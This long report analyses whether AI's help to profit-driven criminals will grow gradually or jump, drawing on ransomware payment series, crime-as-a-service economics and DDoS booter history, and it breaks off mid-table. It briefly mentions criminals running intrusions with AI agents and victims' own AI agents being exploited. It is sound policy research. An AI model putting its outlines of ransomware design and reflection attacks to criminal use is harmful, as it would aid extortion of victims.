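# Will AI's help to criminals stay gradual or bring a sudden jump?

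## The question, and how profit-driven crime takes up technology

In profit-driven cybercrime, people use computers to take money from others. It includes intrusion (breaking into computers and networks), extortion (usually demanding payment to unlock a victim's files or to keep stolen ones private) and fraud. In 2021, Cambridge security researchers reckoned on their blog, Light Blue Touchpaper, that online crime had made up more than half of all property crime in developed countries for about a decade. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) cites estimates of the economic damage that run to hundreds of billions of dollars.

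Cybercrime has already changed from a craft into an industry, as Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026) describe in *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*. In the 1980s and early 1990s, a very small number of skilled enthusiasts built their own tools and broke into a few networks, often with surprising success. Newcomers later learned by running tools that other people had written. Since the 2000s, sellers have rented out the separate parts of a crime as services (crime-as-a-service), so buyers need much less skill.

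Since ChatGPT's release in 2022, generative AI (models that produce text, code, images or speech on request) has given criminals another source of skill and labour. More recently, they have also had AI agents, which plan and carry out a series of actions with software tools. Most people in the field agree that this helps criminals somewhat, but they disagree about whether the help will keep growing gradually or at some point suddenly change the amount or kind of crime.

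Official statements support both answers. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government agency for computer security, judged in May 2025 that AI would almost certainly continue to make parts of an intrusion more effective and efficient, leading to more frequent and intense attacks. Its annual review took a similar view. In *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), the agency thought AI unlikely to change the goals of hostile actors but highly likely to increase their speed, scale and efficiency. Then, on 1 December 2026, it published a post titled *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*. These statements can all be true. The post's title refers to AI's capabilities, which can improve suddenly even if attackers' use of them, the subject of the earlier judgements, changes slowly.

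Hackers who work for governments have different aims and budgets from criminals, and they are relevant to this question only when their tools or methods reach criminals, such as when a secret hacking tool leaks.

Police can handle a gradual rise in crime mostly by budgeting for more investigators as cases come in. A sudden jump would leave them short of staff, and training takes years. The speed of the change also affects how long a company can leave a known weakness unrepaired. AI developers have to decide which models to release, to whom, and with what protections. Most follow if-then rules: if tests show that a model has reached a dangerous capability, they apply certain protections. Murray and colleagues object that such rules rely on capability, which is an imperfect proxy for risk, and that without a measure of risk nobody can tell whether the protections are sufficient. The objection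 matters in practice because holding a model back for six months prevents a great deal of crime if criminals would have used it at once, but very little if they would have taken five years to adopt it.

### Uplift, and the four levels at which a jump can occur

Uplift is how much more an attacker achieves with AI than the same attacker would with the other tools available. A criminal who asks a chatbot for a phishing email (a message that tricks the reader into giving up a password or opening a harmful file) gets no uplift if a template from a crime forum would have worked just as well.

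Murray and colleagues split uplift into four factors. For a given type of attack they estimate the number of attackers *N*, the number of attempts *a* that each makes in a year, the probability *p* that an attempt succeeds, and the damage *d* from each success. In its simplest form the expected yearly damage is a product:

damage = *N* × *a* × *p* × *d*

They estimate the factors once for attackers who make negligible use of AI, and again for attackers whose AI reaches a given score on tests of hacking skill. The uplift is the difference between the two totals.

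Suppose that 1,000 attackers each make 20 attempts a year, that 2% of attempts succeed, and that each success costs the victim $50,000. The damage comes to $20 million a year. If AI raises each of these four numbers by 20%, a modest increase on its own, the damage more than doubles to about $41 million, because the increases multiply (1.2⁴ ≈ 2.07).

The real estimates look somewhat like this. Across nine attack scenarios, Murray and colleagues found that the uplift came from all four factors rather than any single one. In seven of the nine, the best AI systems of the time raised the estimated damage above the baseline. These figures are judgements, not observations of crime. Nine security experts supplied figures for one scenario, and language models were used in place of experts to cover the full set. Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers. The human experts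 also disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities. A sudden change would most likely show in the volume of attacks, where expert opinion gives the least guidance.

*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) makes a related calculation, which expresses the extra attempts that AI makes possible as a fraction of the existing volume and gives them their own success rate. If AI adds half as many attempts again, and the new attempts succeed twice as often as the old ones, damage doubles. The paper adjusts its totals for how a developer releases a model. It also warns that the number of attacks may come to depend on what AI can do instead of on how many people are attacking, which would make its estimates too low. This looks like the most plausible route to a sudden change, because starting another copy of a program takes almost no time compared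 with recruiting and training a criminal.

A jump can occur at any of four levels: capability (what AI can do), access (what criminals can obtain), use (what they do with it), and harm (what victims lose). Public discussion tends to go straight from capability to harm, skipping access and use.

A jump in AI capability may not bring a matching jump in criminals' access to AI, their use of it, or the harm they do. A developer may offer its strongest model only to selected customers, or may fit guardrails, the training and filters that make a model refuse harmful requests. These can limit criminals' access at least until somebody publishes an equally capable open-weight model, whose files anyone can run or alter without the developer's supervision. Criminals who can obtain a tool may still ignore it for years. This delay between a technology becoming available and criminals using it routinely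 is called adoption lag. Ransomware, software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays, dates from 1989 but became a large business only in the 2010s. Criminals who do adopt a tool may use it for work they already did well enough, which saves them time without increasing their victims' losses.

Use of AI can also jump when its capabilities have barely changed. In *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*, Martin (2026) reports that the NCSC saw this rise between September and November 2026, that the attacks exploited no new weaknesses, and that the rise was largely due to cheap models and freely available software for running AI-led intrusions.

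### Measuring a jump in years of growth

In this report, a sudden jump, or discontinuity, is a rise over one short period that would have taken several years at the earlier rate. Its opposite is incremental change. The idea comes from the research group AI Impacts, which looked for abrupt progress in the history of ships, bridges, explosives and other technologies to judge how abruptly AI might advance.

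AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* measures a discontinuity in years of progress at the previous rate. The analyst estimates how fast a series had been growing, calculates how many years it would have taken to reach the newest figure at that rate, and subtracts the years that actually passed. In the group's example, a series that had been rising by two units a year goes from 600 to 800 in five years. The 200-unit increase would have taken 100 years at the old rate, so the discontinuity is 95 years.

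Crime figures more often grow by a percentage, and then logarithms replace the plain division. If a series grows at a yearly rate *g* and then multiplies by *m*, the step contains

years of growth = ln *m* / ln(1 + *g*)

If recorded intrusions grow 20% a year and then multiply by 2.5 in a single year, that year contains about five years of growth at the earlier rate (ln 2.5 / ln 1.2 = 0.916 / 0.182 ≈ 5). Intrusions would then be about four years ahead of the earlier trend.

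AI Impacts ignored jumps equal to less than ten years of progress at the earlier rate, and called a jump "large" only if it reached a hundred years. Those thresholds suit records that go back centuries. A lower threshold makes sense here because few data series on cybercrime cover more than two decades, and a police force would feel the effects of even four extra years of growth arriving at once.

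The subtraction guards against the common mistake of treating a gap in the data as a jump. If a police force publishes no figures for four years, the next figure, five years after the last, might be 2.5 times as high. That rise is as large as before, but five years' worth of growth took five years, so there is no discontinuity.

Even with the formula fixed, an analyst's remaining choices can reverse the verdict, and the earlier growth rate matters most. If intrusions had been growing by 5% a year, the same 2.5-fold increase would equal nearly 19 years of growth; at 60% a year, it would equal about two. An analyst who includes a slow early period in the trend will therefore find a jump, while one who starts from the recent boom will find only a year or two of ordinary growth.

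The length of the measurement period also affects whether a jump is visible. Over a five-year block with four normal years and the year of the jump, the invented series grows by an average of 39% a year instead of 20%, so the jump looks like a somewhat faster climb. Monthly figures can make a temporary rise look like a jump, because a single large campaign can produce a spike that is gone by the next quarter.

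Whether the change looks gradual or sudden also depends on what we count. Suppose attempted intrusions multiply by 2.5 in a year while the share that succeeds falls by half, perhaps because the new attackers are careless. Despite the jump in attempts, successful intrusions would rise by only a quarter, which is little more than one normal year's growth.

Real technologies behave this way too. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) found that nuclear weapons were about 7,000 years ahead of trend in energy released per weight of explosive, but not clearly ahead in energy per dollar, though the evidence on cost is weak. The *Great Eastern*, an enormous civilian steamship, was about 400 years early if ship sizes are assumed to grow exponentially, but only 11 or 13 years early on a curve whose growth rate itself keeps rising. Penicillin is a useful case because deaths are a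 measure of harm, and this famous invention did not put the decline in American syphilis deaths more than ten years ahead of trend.

A lasting change in the growth rate is different from a one-time jump. After printing arrived, the doubling time of European book production fell from 104 years to 43. Such a change can eventually matter more than any single jump, and an analyst who looks only for jumps may miss it for a while. AI Impacts normally waited for two jumps in a row before treating faster growth as the new trend, and separately checked whether each jump was a clear departure from the earlier trend or just noise.

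Of the 38 trends in the AI Impacts collection, 20 contained a jump equal to at least ten years of progress at the earlier rate. That share is easy to misuse because the researchers looked for trends likely to contain jumps, and AI Impacts treats it as a loose upper bound on how common they are. Studies of famous crimes have the same problem, since they leave out the crimes that stayed small.

### A cybercrime as a start-up business

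Whether a jump in AI capability leads to a jump in harm depends on how criminals operate. Anderson, Clayton and colleagues (2021) proposed in *Silicon den* that a cybercrime is best understood as a start-up business. Their framework has six parts: preconditions, barriers to entry, pathways to scale, bottlenecks, weak defenders and saturation.

Suppose a gang sends companies false invoices. The preconditions are whatever must exist before anyone can try the crime, here firms that accept invoices by email and pay by bank transfer. Barriers to entry, such as the need to write a convincing letter in the victim's language, keep newcomers out. A pathway to scale is a way to grow beyond the first few victims. The gang might buy lists of finance staff and pay helpers by the letter. A bottleneck is the step that limits how much of the crime the gang can commit, which could well be the supply of bank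 accounts in other people's names to receive the money. Defenders are weak where the people who could stop the crime lack the means or the motive. The victim's police cannot easily arrest someone abroad, and the bank sees a payment that its customer approved. Saturation is the point at which more attackers or more attempts stop bringing more profit. The gang reaches it when finance offices have seen so many false invoices that they phone every supplier before paying.

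AI lowers the language barrier for this gang and makes the letters cheaper. If it doesn't increase the supply of bank accounts, the gang will send more letters but collect about the same amount of money.

Unlike a start-up, a criminal group cannot raise venture capital or sell shares, so it must pay for new products out of its profits. The post on Light Blue Touchpaper compares this to running a technology company "with the financial infrastructure of an ice-cream stall".

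A shortage of money also helps explain why criminals seldom invent the technology they use. According to Hughes and colleagues, new kinds of exploit (code that takes advantage of a software flaw) rarely if ever come out of the criminal underground, because it lacks the research funds, skills and equipment. They come mainly from universities, security companies and government agencies. Criminals are good at finding ways to earn from mature products that other people made. Even Encrochat, an encrypted phone service popular with organised crime, largely reworked existing technology, and it was built by a specialist supplier rather than an established gang.

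This kind of adaptation is slow in any industry. People try a new tool on a few tasks, most of the trials fail, and others copy the early successes instead of searching for the best use. Criminals also have poor information, no outside capital and competitors who may rob them. In *Beyond the Hype* (2026), published by the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a London think tank on defence and security, Will Lyne and Jamie MacColl argue that criminals tend to innovate when they have to. Badly defended victims are plentiful, so a group whose old methods still make money gains little from spending time and taking risks on new ones.

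That explains long lags well, but only where adoption takes effort. It takes none when a product can do the harmful thing without modification. Hughes and colleagues cite the image generator in Grok, the AI system built into the social network X, which people used in early 2026 to make sexualised images of real people without their consent. Profit was not the motive, but the episode suggests how short the lag can be when nobody has to adapt the technology.

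The same distinction separates the two outer cases that Hughes and colleagues propose for AI and crime. In "Vibercrime", chatbots that write code let more people into the business without changing its economics. In the "Stand-Alone Complex", a seller packages the work of a whole gang into software that one person can run for a passive income. They think such a product could approach a step change, since the seller would have done the adapting once for all buyers.

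### What happens when a bottleneck gives way

The case for gradual change rests mainly on bottlenecks. In 2023 the ransomware group Cl0p used a flaw in MOVEit, a file-transfer program, to steal data relating to more than a thousand victims at once. In their RUSI commentary, Lyne and MacColl report indications that the group then had trouble managing so many. They infer that AI that finds more software flaws will not change the number of ransomware victims much, because ransomware groups never lacked ways into victims' networks.

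This reasoning models crime differently from the arithmetic of Murray and colleagues, which multiplies factors together. In a product, raising any factor raises the total proportionally, so 20% more attempts means 20% more damage, whatever the values of the other factors. If a crime has a bottleneck, the step with the least capacity limits output, and improving any other step adds nothing.

Suppose a gang can break into 50 firms a month, negotiate with 10 and launder the payments of 12, so it collects from 10. An AI system that doubles the break-ins to 100 adds nothing. One that can negotiate with any number of victims raises the total only to 12, because the gang can't launder more payments than that. Both results support the gradualists. But if the gang could launder 200 payments a month, the same negotiating system would take it from 10 victims a month to 50, the number of firms it can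 break into. At a normal growth rate of 20% a year, that increase would take nearly nine years, but with AI it would take only as long as installing the software.

So a bottleneck does not settle whether AI's help to criminals will stay gradual or bring a sudden jump. It can keep years of improvement in the other steps from having much effect until it eases, when they all take effect together. Predicting the outcome requires knowing which step is the bottleneck, whether AI improves that step in particular, and how much spare capacity the other steps have. Criminals do not publish these figures, so the best substitute is to look at what happened when earlier technologies reached them.

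Eight cases provide evidence of this kind, three from before generative AI and five from after it. For each case, this report looks for the adoption lag, the bottleneck that the technology removed (if any), the shape of the growth that followed, and what eventually limited that growth. The older crimes have run long enough to provide all four facts. Experiments provide fewer. A trial that gives AI to some volunteers and not to others measures uplift directly, but it has no adoption lag and no victims. The shape of growth is still unknown for the attacks of autumn 2026, because telling a lasting step from a temporary spike requires figures from after the rise.

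## Ransomware from 1989 to 2026

In December 1989 some 20,000 people, many of them readers of a British computer magazine, received a floppy disk in the post, labelled as an introduction to information about AIDS. The program on the disk counted each time the computer started. After about 90 starts, it scrambled the names of the files on the hard drive and demanded $189, payable by banker's draft, cheque or money order to a post-office box in Panama. Police traced the disks to Joseph Popp, an American biologist, but a British court found him unfit to stand trial.

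The AIDS Trojan already had the basic plan of modern ransomware, but it failed for two reasons. It used the same key to lock and unlock, so specialists who analyzed the program could recover the key, and victims soon had a free repair tool. Payment was also slow and gave the police a lead, because victims had to mail a bank draft to an address in Central America and wait for a remedy to come back.

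Adam Young and Moti Yung solved the technical problem in 1996. Their paper *Cryptovirology* used public-key encryption, in which one key locks a message and a different, private key unlocks it. The attacker puts only the public key into the virus. On each infected computer, the virus generates a new random key, locks the files with it, locks that random key with the public key and wipes the unlocked copy. The victim sends the locked key to the attacker, who unlocks it with the private key and returns the unlocked key in exchange for the ransom. Taking the virus apart no longer helps, because it never contained the private key, and the key one victim buys won't unlock another victim's files.

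The first gang to make serious money from this design released CryptoLocker in September 2013. It spread through email attachments and through a network of hijacked computers that criminals already used for bank fraud. The gang demanded about $300 within three or four days, in bitcoin or prepaid vouchers. Estimates of the gang's income before police broke up the operation in mid-2014 range from $3 million to more than $27 million. The adoption lag was therefore 24 years from Popp's disks, or 17 from the published design.

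### Why the crime began to pay in 2013

The usual explanation for the lag is that criminals had no good way to collect ransoms. But much else changed between 1989 and 2013, so this explanation needs to be tested against others.

A shortage of reachable victims explains the early years of the lag well, but it can't explain the last eight or nine. In 1989 most computers had no network connection, and Popp had to pay for disks and postage. By about 2004, worms and infected emails were reaching hundreds of thousands of machines. Lyne and MacColl point out in their RUSI commentary that the ransomware of the late 2010s shared many of its parts with programs that criminals had used for almost ten years to rob bank accounts.

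Some criminals had learned the technique by 2006, when the makers of Gpcode, an early ransomware family, were using public-key encryption. They took payment through online currencies such as e-gold, run by companies that could freeze an account or hand its records to the police, and Gpcode never became a large business. A few years later, other gangs locked victims' screens behind a fake police notice, without encrypting any files, and demanded a "fine" in prepaid vouchers. The security company Symantec estimated in 2012 that these gangs were taking at least $5 million a year. They earned more than Gpcode with no encryption but a more workable means of payment. This comparison is the best evidence that payment was the bottleneck, though the two groups of gangs also differed in other ways, such as how widely they spread their programs.

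Vouchers also limited the size of ransoms, because each one held only a few hundred dollars. Coveware's *The Silent Ransom Group Leak Shows Why Paying for Silence Fails* (2026) gives a median payment of $400,000 for the third quarter of 2026 among the victims the company advises. A victim paying that sum in $500 vouchers would need 800 of them. Bitcoin can carry any amount to any country, and no company can reverse the transfer. It still accounts for 97% of the ransomware transactions that financial institutions report to the US Treasury, according to American Banker's *Banks paid $370M in ransoms to cybercriminals in 2024*.

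Even so, bitcoin explains only part of the timing. It had existed since January 2009, and CryptoLocker's victims could still choose to pay with vouchers. The large sums came only at the end of the 2010s. RUSI's commentary lists cryptocurrency as one of six drivers of that later growth. The others were the shift from targeting individuals to targeting organisations, attacks run by hand and tailored to the victim, specialisation, business-like structures, and brands that victims could recognise and trust to keep a bargain. Lyne and MacColl describe these as innovations in business rather than technology.

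After Bitcoin removed one limit on ransomware gangs, the next was how much a victim could afford. Someone with a locked home computer might pay $300. A Los Angeles hospital paid about $17,000 in February 2016. By contrast, WannaCry, a worm that spread through a leaked government exploit in 2017, infected hundreds of thousands of computers but collected very little.

From the mid-2010s, ransomware groups used affiliate programmes to recruit the labour for attacks on larger targets. In this form of crime-as-a-service, a core group writes the ransomware and runs the payment site. Affiliates break into the networks and usually keep most of the ransom, often 70% to 80%. The work became specialised enough for some people to earn a salary. Chainalysis's *The 2025 Crypto Crime Report* (2025) describes the US case against Rostislav Panev, an alleged LockBit developer, in which the group's administrator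 sent him about $10,000 a month from July 2023 to early 2024.

As victims learned to keep backups, they had less reason to pay to unlock their files. In November 2019 a gang called Maze responded by copying a company's files before encrypting them, then publishing some when the company refused to pay. In this method, called double extortion, the victim makes one payment both to get the data back and to keep it private. Gangs could have copied files years earlier, but it became worth the trouble when backups began to reduce the income from encryption alone. This fits Lyne and MacColl's view that criminals innovate when they have to.

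### Ransom payments, year by year

Bitcoin also made the crime measurable, because every transfer appears on a public ledger. Chainalysis, a company that traces these transfers, publishes the longest worldwide series on ransom payments. FinCEN (2025), the US Treasury's financial crimes unit, compiles a separate series from reports that financial institutions must file.

| Year | Chainalysis, worldwide ($ million) | FinCEN, US reports ($ million) |
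|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 220 | |
| 2020 | 905 | |
| 2021 | 983 | |
| 2022 | 567 | about 620 |
| 2023 | 1,250 | about 1,100 |
| 2024 | 892 | 734 |
| 2025 | 820, likely to reach about 900 | |

The worldwide totals for 2019 and 2020 come from the early 2024 edition of Chainalysis's series. ASIS International's *Global Ransomware Payments Reached $1.1B in 2023* reports the same edition's figures for 2021 and 2022. The American figure for 2022 follows from FinCEN's statement that payments rose 77% in 2023.

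All the worldwide totals are minimums, and they grow as Chainalysis links more accounts to gangs. Its first figure for 2020 was just under $350 million, well under half of the later one. The Record's *Ransomware payments dropped in 2025 as attack numbers reached record levels* reports a smaller revision for 2024, from $813 million to $892 million. A recent fall of a few percent is therefore little evidence of a real decline. Ratios between neighbouring years change less when the totals are revised. The 2020 total was about four times the 2019 total in the estimates made at the time, and it still is in the revised ones.

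That fourfold rise is the clearest break in the series. Converting it into years of growth requires an earlier growth rate, and the early figures are poor, but CryptoLocker's income can serve as a rough starting point. If gangs took $27 million in 2014 and $220 million in 2019, payments grew by about 52% a year, and the rise in 2020 equalled about 3.4 years of growth at that rate (ln 4.11 / ln 1.52). If they took only $3 million in 2014, payments grew by about 136% a year, and the rise equalled only 1.6 years of growth. CryptoLocker was not the only gang, so the true starting point was probably higher, which supports the 3.4-year figure. By the definition used in this report, 2020 was a modest discontinuity, about two years ahead of trend.

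The formula does not work for 2013 itself because it divides by earlier growth, which was close to zero, so any rise looks like centuries of progress. The figures show only that ransomware, after more than two decades of negligible income, began earning a measurable amount within months of CryptoLocker's release.

No new technique accompanied the break in 2020. Double extortion was a few months old, affiliate programmes had matured, and gangs had turned to large organisations. The pandemic also sent office staff home, often with hastily arranged remote access. These changes came so close together that we can't separate their effects using annual totals. Still, they fit the earlier account of bottlenecks, in which several improvements build up and then take effect together.

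The growth stopped after 2020. The record total in 2023 was only 27% above the total for 2021, though it looks like a jump beside 2022, when payments had fallen by 42%. Payments then fell again, and the 2025 total, even at the expected $900 million, is no higher than the total for 2020, although generative AI had been on sale for three years. A second tracing company, TRM Labs, puts ransoms in 2025 at around $850 million and roughly steady, according to Crowdfund Insider's *Ransomware Activity Continues to Expand But Payments to Bad Actors Stagnated* (2026).

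Police action explains part of the decline. British and American agencies disrupted LockBit in early 2024, and *The 2025 Crypto Crime Report* records that the gang's income fell by about 79% in the second half of that year. The BlackCat group had meanwhile disappeared with its affiliates' money, and no other group quickly took over the two gangs' market share. In FinCEN's data, the number of incidents fell only slightly, from 1,512 in 2023 to 1,476 in 2024, but the total paid fell by a third, so gangs were getting less from each victim on average.

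More victims were also refusing to pay. According to Chainalysis figures in Computing's *Ransomware payments at record low*, 78.9% of victims paid in 2022, 72.2% in 2023 and 63.8% in 2024. *Total Ransomware Payments Stagnate for Second Consecutive Year, While Attacks Escalate* (Chainalysis, 2026) puts the share at 28% for 2025. The last drop is suspiciously steep. The number of victims listed on gangs' websites rose by 50% in 2025, partly because some groups reposted old victims or copied each other's, and these false listings make it look as though more victims are refusing to pay.

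Other samples give different levels but show the same trend. Coveware's clients resolved nearly 80% of incidents without paying in the third quarter of 2026. In annual surveys by Semperis, which sells protection for login systems, the share of victims who paid fell from 78% in 2024 to 69% in 2025 and 59% in 2026.

Ransom totals measure what criminals earn, which is only a fraction of what victims lose. The 2025 attack on the carmaker Jaguar Land Rover caused an estimated $2.5 billion of economic damage, about three times the total ransoms Chainalysis traced that year. Sophos' *The State of Ransomware 2026* (2026), a survey of 2,158 security and technology managers at organisations hit by ransomware, found that the median payment fell while the average cost of recovery rose. Harm could therefore jump while payments stay flat, and no yearly series of total losses is good enough to show it.

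The number of attacks has been growing, although sources differ on the rate. The 50% rise in listings for 2025 contrasts with a rise of only 8% in TechCentral.ie's *Autonomous attacks ushered cybercrime into AI era in 2025* (2026). Gangs claimed 4,641 victims in the first half of 2026, 6% more than the 4,381 a year earlier, according to figures from the security company Bitdefender in Inside IT's *35 Schweizer Ransomware-Opfer im ersten Halbjahr* (2026). *Ransomware Surges in July After Q2 Lull* (Coker, 2026) reports 19% more attacks in July than in June, but one month's rise after a quiet quarter is no evidence of a new trend.

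### What AI has changed so far

Lyne and MacColl expect AI's effect to be gradual because the difficulty of breaking in never held ransomware gangs back. They must also choose victims who can pay, judge how much to demand, negotiate with each one and keep track of them all.

Prices also suggest that access to companies' networks is not the bottleneck for ransomware. Specialists called initial access brokers break into companies and sell the entry to other criminals. The security company Darkweb IQ told Chainalysis that the average price of such access fell from about $1,427 in early 2023 to $439 in early 2026, partly because of tools that use AI. Brokers received at least $14 million in 2025, less than 2% of what ransomware gangs took in. If access had been the bottleneck, a fall of more than two thirds in its price should have led to many more ransoms, but the totals show no such increase.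 Payments to ransomware gangs do tend to rise in the 30 days after unusually large payments to brokers, which could mean that access limits the gangs after all, but they may simply buy more access when they have the staff to exploit it.

Cl0p's MOVEit campaign of 2023 is RUSI's main example of a gang with too many victims to manage, but the group still made a great deal of money from it. TechTarget reports, from Chainalysis data, that Cl0p collected more than $100 million from the campaign, and that this was 44.8% of all ransomware income in June 2023. If other gangs' income was unaffected, one software flaw raised that month's total by about four fifths. In 2025 Cl0p used another previously unknown flaw, in Oracle's business software, against hundreds of organisations. A steady supply of such flaws might turn occasional spikes in ransomware income into a lasting rise. The 2025 campaign is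 some evidence against that, since it did not lift the year's total.

The commentary uses JADEPUFFER as its example of ransomware that uses AI agents. Reports had presented it as a sign that such attacks were becoming automatic. Lyne and MacColl reply that a person still directed the choice of targets, built the infrastructure and oversaw the attacks at every stage. The AI saved labour, but the business otherwise worked as before. Leaked chats show members of another gang, Black Basta, discussing even more ordinary uses of ChatGPT, such as writing phishing emails, fixing faulty code and checking stolen email addresses. A lone operator's use of a coding agent to carry out extortion, discussed later with other intrusions run by AI, is harder to reconcile with Lyne and MacColl's argument.

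A much more dramatic figure appeared in October 2026, in CBS News' *AI linked to 84% of ransomware attacks, new report finds*. The figure comes from Semperis' *Ransomware Risk Report*, which states that 84% of attacks "weaponized AI in some way". According to Pogorelec (2026), *Ransomware pressure now reaches employees’ homes and families*, it is based on a survey of 1,200 IT and security professionals, all at organisations that had suffered at least one successful ransomware attack. The text of the CBS story makes clear that the 84% is a share of these victims, but its headline presents it as a share of attacks. The two shares can differ because 69% of the organisations had been hit more than once in a year.

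"Linked" also covers two different things. In the survey, 40% of respondents reported an "AI-based" ransomware attack, and 44% said that attackers had exploited their own company's AI agents or systems. The two figures add up to exactly 84%, which suggests that Semperis combined them. If so, in more than half of the total, the victim's AI was a way in, whether or not the criminals used any AI themselves. A badly protected AI assistant may be a serious danger, but it is not uplift as this report defines it.

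The remaining 40% depends on what victims could tell about their attackers. Victims usually can't tell whether a person or a chatbot wrote a well-written email, and "AI-based" could mean anything from a polished email to an intrusion run by an agent. Survey results also vary widely with the question asked. In IBM's *More Than One in Five Malicious UK Breaches are AI Generated* (2026), just over a quarter of organisations worldwide reported AI-generated attacks of any kind. In a survey by the security company Proofpoint, 65% of ransomware victims thought AI had made the attack more effective. Yet Proofpoint's strategy chief, quoted in Greenberg's *AI Enhanced Two Thirds of Ransomware Attacks*, said that AI "hasn't fundamentally changed ransomware", though it had improved the attacks that lead to it.

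So the 84% figure does little to weaken Lyne and MacColl's case. Even if it were sound, it would measure how widely gangs use AI, and nearly all of them could use it without any of them earning more. A bigger problem for their case is that they expect AI agents to spread widely only if existing methods become much less profitable, and the falling payment rates suggest that this is already happening. Corsin Camichel, whose service eCrime.ch counts the gangs' claimed victims, told Chainalysis that attackers appear to be "working harder for diminishing returns". Refusals to pay may lead gangs to change their methods, as backups led them to adopt double extortion.

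Some groups have stopped encrypting altogether. Coveware describes a shift in 2026 towards stealing data and threatening to publish it, which saves the gang the work of deploying ransomware. Finding the damaging documents among thousands of useless ones is then the hard part, often because they are in a language the thieves read badly, and AI is good at this. A group called FulcrumSec has used a language model to search stolen data for leverage in negotiations, according to research by GuidePoint Security that RUSI cites. FulcrumSec entered Coveware's list of the most active groups in the third quarter of 2026, with 4% of cases, though many things besides AI could explain that.

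Sorting stolen data is also the step where a sudden change seems most possible. When British police took over LockBit's systems in 2024, they found that the group had never deleted stolen data, even for victims who had paid. Other gangs have presumably kept theirs too, since storage is cheap, and in March 2026 criminals opened a marketplace called Leak Bazaar to sell such material. If an AI system made old files worth exploiting, criminals could use it on years of stolen data at once, without any new break-ins. Much of that data will be out of date, and victims now say they refuse to pay mainly because they can't check whether a thief has deleted anything, which AI can't change. But criminals could also use the old files to defraud the people named in them, which doesn't depend on anyone paying a ransom.

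## Denial-of-service attacks for hire

A denial-of-service attack sends a website or an internet connection so much traffic that real users can't get through. In a distributed attack (DDoS), the traffic comes from many machines at once, so blocking any one of them doesn't stop the attack.

Denial-of-service attacks first became well known as a form of protest. Supporters of the Anonymous movement used their own computers to attack websites, and it took many people to bring a site down. Splinter groups later used networks of hijacked computers for harassment, and the practice spread among online gamers, some of whom wanted to disconnect an opponent mid-match. Few gamers could build or run such a network, but websites called booters, or stressers, let them rent one.

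*Booting the Booters* (Collier, Thomas and colleagues, 2019) puts the usual price at $10 to $20 for a month of attacks. The customer opens an account, pays and enters the victim's address. An attack typically lasts five or ten minutes and can cut off a home connection or an unprotected website. Most customers make no money from the attacks. The owners of these services, known as booters, do make money, though usually very little. One booter, vDOS, reportedly earned its operators more than $600,000 in two years. Webstresser, the largest of its time, had over 136,000 registered users when police closed it in April 2018 (Kelly, *DDoS Marketplace Shut Down After Europol Operation*). Sophos (2018) reported that Europol, the EU's police agency, had linked it to more than four million attacks.

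### How a tool becomes a service

Booters are one of the clearest examples of crime-as-a-service, because the buyer needs no skill. *Cybercrime is (often) boring*, by Collier, Clayton and colleagues, describes how such services develop. A skilled person writes a tool and packages it for sale to people who couldn't have written it. Many buyers still need help setting it up and keeping it running, and eventually sellers charge for that help instead of the tool.

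Zeus, a program for stealing bank logins, went through all these steps. It appeared in 2007 and sold for several thousand dollars a copy. Buyers also needed a configuration file for each bank they wanted to rob, and their own way of infecting victims' computers. Then the source code leaked, and nobody had a reason to pay for the program any more. Most would-be users still couldn't run it, so people with moderate skill began charging a monthly fee to configure and maintain it for them.

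Booter customers never handle the software. The owner rents the servers, runs the website, collects payments and answers complaints by ticket or live chat. When the service goes down, the owner may add a day or two to everyone's subscription as compensation. Many small booters only resell attacks from larger ones. One owner told interviewers that 70% of his site's power came from other sites. Police later redirected seized booter addresses to a page run by researchers. In *Assessing the Aftermath*, Vu, Kristoff and colleagues (2025) counted the automated orders still arriving there from resellers and heavy users. Ten suppliers accounted for 97% of these orders.

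### Dull work and distrust

*Cybercrime is (often) boring* draws on eleven interviews with people who ran booters and an archive of posts from crime forums. The interviewees spent most of their time on maintenance. They rented and configured servers, moved to new hosting companies when the old ones threw them out, searched for new machines to exploit, and dealt with confused customers. Other hackers gave them little respect for this work and noticed it only when something broke. Forum moderators, who read hundreds of posts and abuse reports, often earned around $20 a month or nothing.

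Many of these people got bored and left. One had lost all motivation after almost a year, and said of a booter that "providing the power to run it is the tricky part". Competent server managers were scarce, and a booter could quickly lose its customers after losing one.

Eleven interviews about one type of cybercrime are weak evidence about other types. The alleged LockBit developer's pay of about $10,000 a month would make dull work easier to bear. But ransomware gangs also need customer support, because victims have to believe that paying will get their files back.

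These buyers and sellers have good reason to distrust each other. In *The Cybercrime Industry* (2025), Lusthaus asks how an industry could grow under such conditions. The economist Douglass North argued that people cooperate easily when they are few, deal with each other repeatedly and know each other's record. Online criminals are numerous and anonymous, and a seller who cheats can return under a new name. A cheated buyer can't go to court or threaten someone whose name and address are unknown.

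Lusthaus argues that criminals have built institutions (shared rules and ways of enforcing them) that let strangers rely on reputation and punishment. On a forum, buyers leave public feedback, a trusted third party may hold the payment until the goods arrive, and moderators ban cheats. Part of the dull work is therefore maintaining trust. The evidence comes from almost 250 interviews in 20 countries with police, security professionals and former criminals, and from court documents and forum archives. Because the former criminals interviewed had retired or been caught, the evidence probably describes established trades better than the newest ones.

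The police can also exploit distrust. Around the end of 2022 Britain's National Crime Agency (NCA) ran fake booters that warned anyone who registered. The sites received only about 7,000 visits in two months, but Light Blue Touchpaper's *Taking Down Booters* explains that the larger aim was to make customers wonder whether the next booter they tried belonged to the police.

### Attack numbers before and after police action

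Many booters use a method called reflection. The booter sends small requests to badly configured machines, with the victim's address forged as the sender, and the machines send much larger replies to the victim. Researchers at Cambridge run decoys that look like such machines, so they can count attacks and see who the victims are.

In the United States and several European countries, attack counts were flat until the start of 2017, then grew steadily for two years, mostly through one newly popular type of reflection attack. *Booting the Booters* estimates a trend of about 1% a week, which compounds to 68% a year. On that trend, recorded attacks rose from about 29,000 a week in June 2016 to just over 100,000 at the end of 2018. This was a change in the growth rate rather than a one-time jump.

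The researchers looked for periods when attacks fell well below the level expected from the trend and the season, then compared the dates with police actions and court cases. Vu and colleagues used a similar method to study the operations of 2022 and 2023, with data from several sources.

| Event | Change in attacks | Duration |
|---|---|---|
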